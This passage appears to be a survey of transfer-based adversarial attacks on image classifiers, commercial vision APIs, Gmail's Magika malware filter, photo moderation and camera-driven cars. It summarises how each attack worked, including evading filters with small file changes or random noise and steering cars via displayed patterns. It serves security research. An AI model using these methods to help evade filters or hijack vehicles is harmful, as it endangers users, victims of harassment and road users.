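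Passing a test with one zero-knowledge attack is weak evidence of security even against other zero-knowledge attackers. GHOST with a standard surrogate succeeded against Swin-L only 0.53% of the time, so Swin-L would have passed a test that used it, but the robust surrogate raised the success rate fifteenfold.

A test with full access is more informative, because a model that resists every change within the budget also resists every transferred example within it. But no practical attack covers every change, and a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. The adversarially trained Inception v3 did better against a one-step attack with full access than against the same attack transferred from another network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test a defence both with and without access to its parameters.

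## How realistic the zero-knowledge setting is

Zero-knowledge tests matter for security only if real attackers work under similar conditions. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because the question combines several others:

- Can the attacker query the target beforehand?
- Can the attacker get a model that resembles the target?
- Does the change have to be too small for people to notice?
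- How many attempts does the attacker get?
- Is there a cheaper way to achieve the same goal?

The zero-knowledge definition rules out queries but doesn't specify other conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets or whether they see the results. These conditions can vary independently. A spammer may send millions of messages without ever seeing the filter's decisions, while someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with a mask finds out at once whether it worked.

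### Does the change have to be invisible?

Most experiments on transfer allow only a small change to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether any real attacker faces that limit. They sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, then looked for a real system to match each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
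|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | No compelling example |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
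| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal stream will accept a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen, as long as they can follow the match. In many of the examples, a less visible change would help the attacker, perhaps by delaying discovery, but the attacker could still use a more obvious one. Yet Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker makes a small change to a randomly chosen input.

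The usual perturbation budget is also a poor measure of what people see. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but changes many pixel values greatly. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch with fake login pages, where users noticed added typos much more than larger visual changes, such as a new background.

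This affects how to read the success rates of transfer attacks, because larger changes transfer more often. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter could use a budget of 0.1 or more, where even poor surrogates have produced strong attacks. Results at 4/255 may therefore understate what this attacker could do. But an attacker who can make large changes may not need a surrogate.

### Is there a cheaper way?

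A common example of an adversarial attack is a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that making such a sign takes expertise and that the attack may not transfer to the car's model. Knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers generally prefer simple methods like this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were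 unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks that still worked.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts don't capture this difference in time, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should include human labour in the cost of an attack. They reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included labour.

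This evidence can't show that attackers never use gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues themselves concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and a successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary mistake. The phishing data cover only pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would miss any attack strong enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless.

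Later work still describes such attacks as rare. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause harm on a production system. They give the usual explanation, that such an attack is rarely the easiest option, but present an email filter for which they think it might be.

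The objection applies more to gradient attacks than to the zero-knowledge setting. Someone who crops a video or rewords a message without seeing any reply from the filter also meets the definition of a zero-knowledge attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. This is partly because the detectors' features are closely linked and an attacker can't change them freely. The paper describes the most practical attacks as simple blind changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. The zero-knowledge setting may therefore be common even if attacks with a surrogate are rare.

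### Can the attacker learn from the target?

The zero-knowledge setting is most realistic when the target has no public interface, as with a company's intrusion detector, which isn't meant for outsiders to query. Carlini (2021) describes malware detection as a similar case, where the attacker has almost no query access and knows neither the model nor the features it uses.

Attackers may struggle to observe a system's decisions even when millions of people use it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. Because the result depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer whose message fails can't easily tell which layer stopped it and learns little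 about how to change the next one. Apruzzese and colleagues think that attackers with limited knowledge are more common in practice, which would make a defence that works only against them worth having.

The zero-knowledge setting is arguably unrealistic because attackers can usually get some feedback from the target. Many services answer queries for a small fee, and attackers can often learn something from systems that don't. A spammer can send a message to their own account and see whether it arrives, and someone who uploads a forbidden picture can check whether it is still there the next day. Each of these observations gives the attacker a label, though it may be late and unreliable.

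A few labels can greatly improve a transfer attack by letting the attacker choose among surrogates. In Mamede and colleagues' study of deepfake detectors, the best surrogate for each image did far better than a typical one.

Feedback also helps an attacker keep an attack working over time. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the attacker's method does not depend on the owner's model, it always produces the same distribution of inputs, so the owner can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. A zero-knowledge attack may therefore work well at first and then stop working, and an attacker who never learns the outcome won't know when to change the method. However, the owner can respond only after noticing the attack, and a single success may be all the attacker wanted.

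### Are laboratory tests too generous?

In other ways, published experiments give zero-knowledge attackers unrealistic advantages. Their surrogate often has the same labels as the target and was trained on the same dataset, and the altered image reaches the target without any processing. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers usually study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

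*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studies how much these conditions matter by attacking four commercial image services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The attacker didn't know each model's architecture, size or training method, and the companies' training data were far larger and noisier than an academic dataset.

The services also gave answers that were hard to score. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%, none of which is wrong. Mao and colleagues therefore went through each service's answers to the unaltered pictures and listed the labels that matched each class. They ignored answers with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, whose confidence figures tend to be lower.

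### 36,000 altered images per task

Mao and colleagues tested two tasks: recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. Google's service didn't offer the second task. For each task, they altered each of 200 photographs in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial images.

The 180 settings combined 20 surrogates with nine attack methods. Eighteen of the surrogates were ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining on ImageNet, each trained on ordinary data, data with random transformations or data with adversarial examples. The other two were VGG-16 and Inception v3. The object surrogates trained on roughly 500 images per class, so this attacker had far less data than the companies did. The perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 left some visible noise, and Mao and colleagues call the experiment a stress test.

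For objects, they counted two kinds of success. An untargeted attack succeeded if the service's answer contained no label for the original object. A targeted attack succeeded if the answer included the wrong label that the surrogate had given. An attack could succeed in one way without the other, since a service can return both labels. The table shows averages over the 162 ResNet settings.

| Service | Objects, untargeted | Objects, targeted | Female faces classified as male | Male faces classified as female |
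|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | not available | not available |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these averages. They are a better guide to zero-knowledge attacks than the best result, because finding the best setting requires the services' answers. They are far below the success rates of attacks between ImageNet networks at smaller budgets. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, since the results depend on the ten classes, the lists of matching labels and the confidence thresholds.

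A well-informed attacker would not pick an attack method at random. In the object task, the one-step gradient-sign method succeeded about seven percentage points more often than ten-step PGD. None of the nine methods used momentum or random transformations of the input, which have greatly improved transfer in experiments. The averages therefore probably understate what a skilled attacker could have achieved in 2022, although the large perturbation budget biases them upward.

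Another test by Mao and colleagues makes it hard to say how much the surrogates contributed. Without computing gradients, they moved every value in an image up or down by 0.1 at random, and drew new noise until the surrogate made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. The resulting images succeeded 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS, well above the averages in the table. Unless the surrogate's role in choosing the noise was very important, an attacker who only wanted to cause an error with changes of this size would not have needed a gradient attack.

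### Which laboratory findings held up?

Mao and colleagues then compared their results with six conclusions from earlier research.

| Laboratory conclusion | On the commercial services |
|---|---|
| The one-step method transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than Carlini and Wagner's attack | Held |
| Untargeted examples transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Held in part: both kinds had some success |
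| A larger maximum change per pixel value improves transfer | Held in part: the overall size of the change mattered much more |
| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed: a medium depth was sometimes best |
| VGG surrogates transfer to all targets, others mostly within their own family | Failed: no architecture was best throughout |
| Fooling the surrogate by a wider margin in its raw scores improves transfer | Failed: only the margin in its probabilities was a reliable guide |

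Untargeted success had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the Euclidean length of the change to the input, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any single value. The test with random noise fits this, because moving every value by the full budget gives the greatest length the budget allows. The correlation with length also helps explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack did badly, since it looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

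The finding on simple surrogates contradicts earlier advice, but the earlier theory about uneven losses could still be right. Demontis and colleagues had measured complexity by how much a surrogate's loss varied between training sets, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. An attacker can't simply pick the smallest network, because depth had no consistent effect. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version did about eight percentage points better than those with 11, 13 or 19 layers. Among ResNets, depth made no clear difference for objects, and the shallowest did best for faces.

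Pretraining also had mixed effects. On the object task, it lowered untargeted success by about two percentage points and raised targeted success by the same amount, while on faces it raised both. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between surrogate and target is hard to define, because a more similar surrogate should have improved both kinds of attack. The effects are small, but they show that an attacker can't judge a surrogate by its accuracy alone.

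These figures describe the services as they were when Mao and colleagues tested them. The services have changed since, and Amazon had already said that its own kept learning from new data. Jia and colleagues' 2026 attack on commercial vision-language models had much higher success rates than the targeted attacks here, even with a smaller budget, although the models, methods and scoring all differ. The 2022 averages are therefore not good evidence of a ceiling on success rates against commercial systems in general.

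### Three cases

The five questions have different answers for a malware filter, a service that moderates uploaded photographs and a self-driving car.

| | Malware filter | Photo moderator | Driving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker query it? | Sometimes, by sending a file and seeing whether it arrives | About one answer per upload, perhaps late | Not directly, but the car's movements are visible |
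| Can the attacker get a similar model? | Yes, if the owner has published a component | Probably a rough equivalent | Perhaps another version of the same model |
| Must the change be invisible? | No, but the file must still work | No, but the content must remain clear | No, but passengers should not become suspicious |
| How many attempts? | Many | As many as the accounts survive | Continuous during the drive |
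| Is there a cheaper way? | Often, with known ways of disguising code | Often, by cropping or re-filming | Possibly, by diverting traffic |
| Which attack fits best? | Blind changes or transfer if the filter is private, white-box if it is public | Transfer for one upload, label-only queries for many | Transfer corrected by feedback |

### A malware filter

Nasr and colleagues think an adversarial attack on Gmail's filter may be practical. The filter first checks attachments for signs of known malware. Further software, including a neural network called Magika, then works out each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a document for something else, the file goes to the wrong scanner, which is less likely to recognise the malware. An attacker who fools Magika can therefore avoid the harder job of fooling the specialised scanner.

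Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. With Google's permission, and sending files only to themselves, they confirmed that some of these samples got past the whole system. The size of the change here measures only how difficult the attack is. It doesn't affect whether anyone would notice, because nobody looks at the bytes, and malware authors already rewrite and encrypt entire files.

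This was not a zero-knowledge attack. Google had published Magika, and Gmail's version had the same parameters, so the researchers could compute gradients on the target itself. They guessed that the two versions were the same and checked by sending several files through Gmail, which counts as query access. The attack is a counterexample to the claim that gradient attacks are never the easiest option, but it was a demonstration by researchers, most of them at Google, and doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

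Google has since deployed a new version that depends on a small set of secrets. An attacker without these secrets must use queries or transfer. According to Nasr and colleagues, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes of a file succeeds only 20% of the time. Some secrecy, together with a better defence, made an attack much harder here, even though most of the design was public.

A private filter with no published parts comes closer to the zero-knowledge setting. The attacker can train a surrogate on public malware but can't be sure that the filter uses the same features, so transfer is less promising than with photographs. Changes that rewrite the whole file may be a better choice. Even this case isn't strictly zero-knowledge if the attacker has an account behind the same filter, because they can send test messages to see what gets through.

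### A photo-upload moderator

Gilmer and colleagues describe two people who might want to defeat a filter on a social network. One wants to harass someone by posting a particular compromising picture, which must still clearly show that person. The other wants to post any forbidden content at all. Neither needs the change to the image to be invisible, so the tight limits on image changes in most experiments don't apply.

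Suppose each altered picture has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. A harasser who needs one particular picture to get through succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who will accept any picture can upload 20 different ones, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A low success rate per picture therefore protects the harasser's victim much better than it protects the service. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because the pictures might all come from the same surrogate and fail for the same reason.

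The zero-knowledge setting fits an uploader's first attempt to get a picture past a filter. After that, the uploader can see which pictures stay up and adjust the next one, although a picture may also disappear because another user reported it. Because uploaders lose accounts over flagged pictures, it makes sense to start with transferred examples and test against the filter sparingly. But the uploader may not need adversarial examples at all if cropping the picture or photographing it on a screen is enough to evade the filter.

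### A driving model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, studied an attack on self-driving cars that steer mainly by camera. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patterns that make the driving model steer left, right or straight on. The attacker aims to lead the car to a place they have chosen while it appears to drive normally.

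The attacker makes a set of patterns in advance, each for a different steering angle. During the drive, a rear-facing camera records how the car responds, and a program switches to a stronger or weaker pattern when the car strays from the attacker's route. In a simulator, an attacker with access to the driving model's parameters brought the car to the chosen place on 34 of 39 routes, and the result was the same for both driving models tested.

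To test transfer, Sun and colleagues made the patterns on one version of a driving model and used them against two others, on four routes each. The versions had different internal sizes and final layers, but all processed the camera image with a ResNet-34 backbone. The car followed the attacker's whole route in six of the eight runs, and 89% and 79% of it in the other two, although the paper's text gives 100% for all eight. Both incomplete runs were on the version that had received further training.

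Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker has neither the target's parameters nor direct access to its outputs. It doesn't meet the zero-knowledge definition, for two reasons. The attacker watches the car's movements, which depend on the model's outputs, so a different model would have led to different patterns on the screen. The attacker may also know something about the architecture, since the paper assumes that people can infer likely design choices from the car's make and model.

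An attacker could still plausibly have a related surrogate. A manufacturer may update its software while keeping the same backbone, and someone who obtained an older version could use it to attack a newer one. The test covers that situation, though with only four routes, and leaves out attackers who have to guess the backbone.

In a separate test without feedback, Sun and colleagues put a phone on the back of a small remote-controlled car and displayed patterns in a fixed order to a second car behind it. The second car had instructions to drive straight, but it steered left by an average of 20.5 degrees when the phone showed the pattern for left, and right by 13.1 degrees when it showed the pattern for right. This suggests that the patterns could work without constant correction, but the test was a short indoor drive and not part of the transfer test.

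A true zero-knowledge version would combine both difficulties, since the attacker would have to make the patterns on an unrelated model and fix their order beforehand. There is reason to expect it to do much worse, because small steering errors add up over a long route if nobody corrects them, and the attacker would lose the advantage of a shared backbone.
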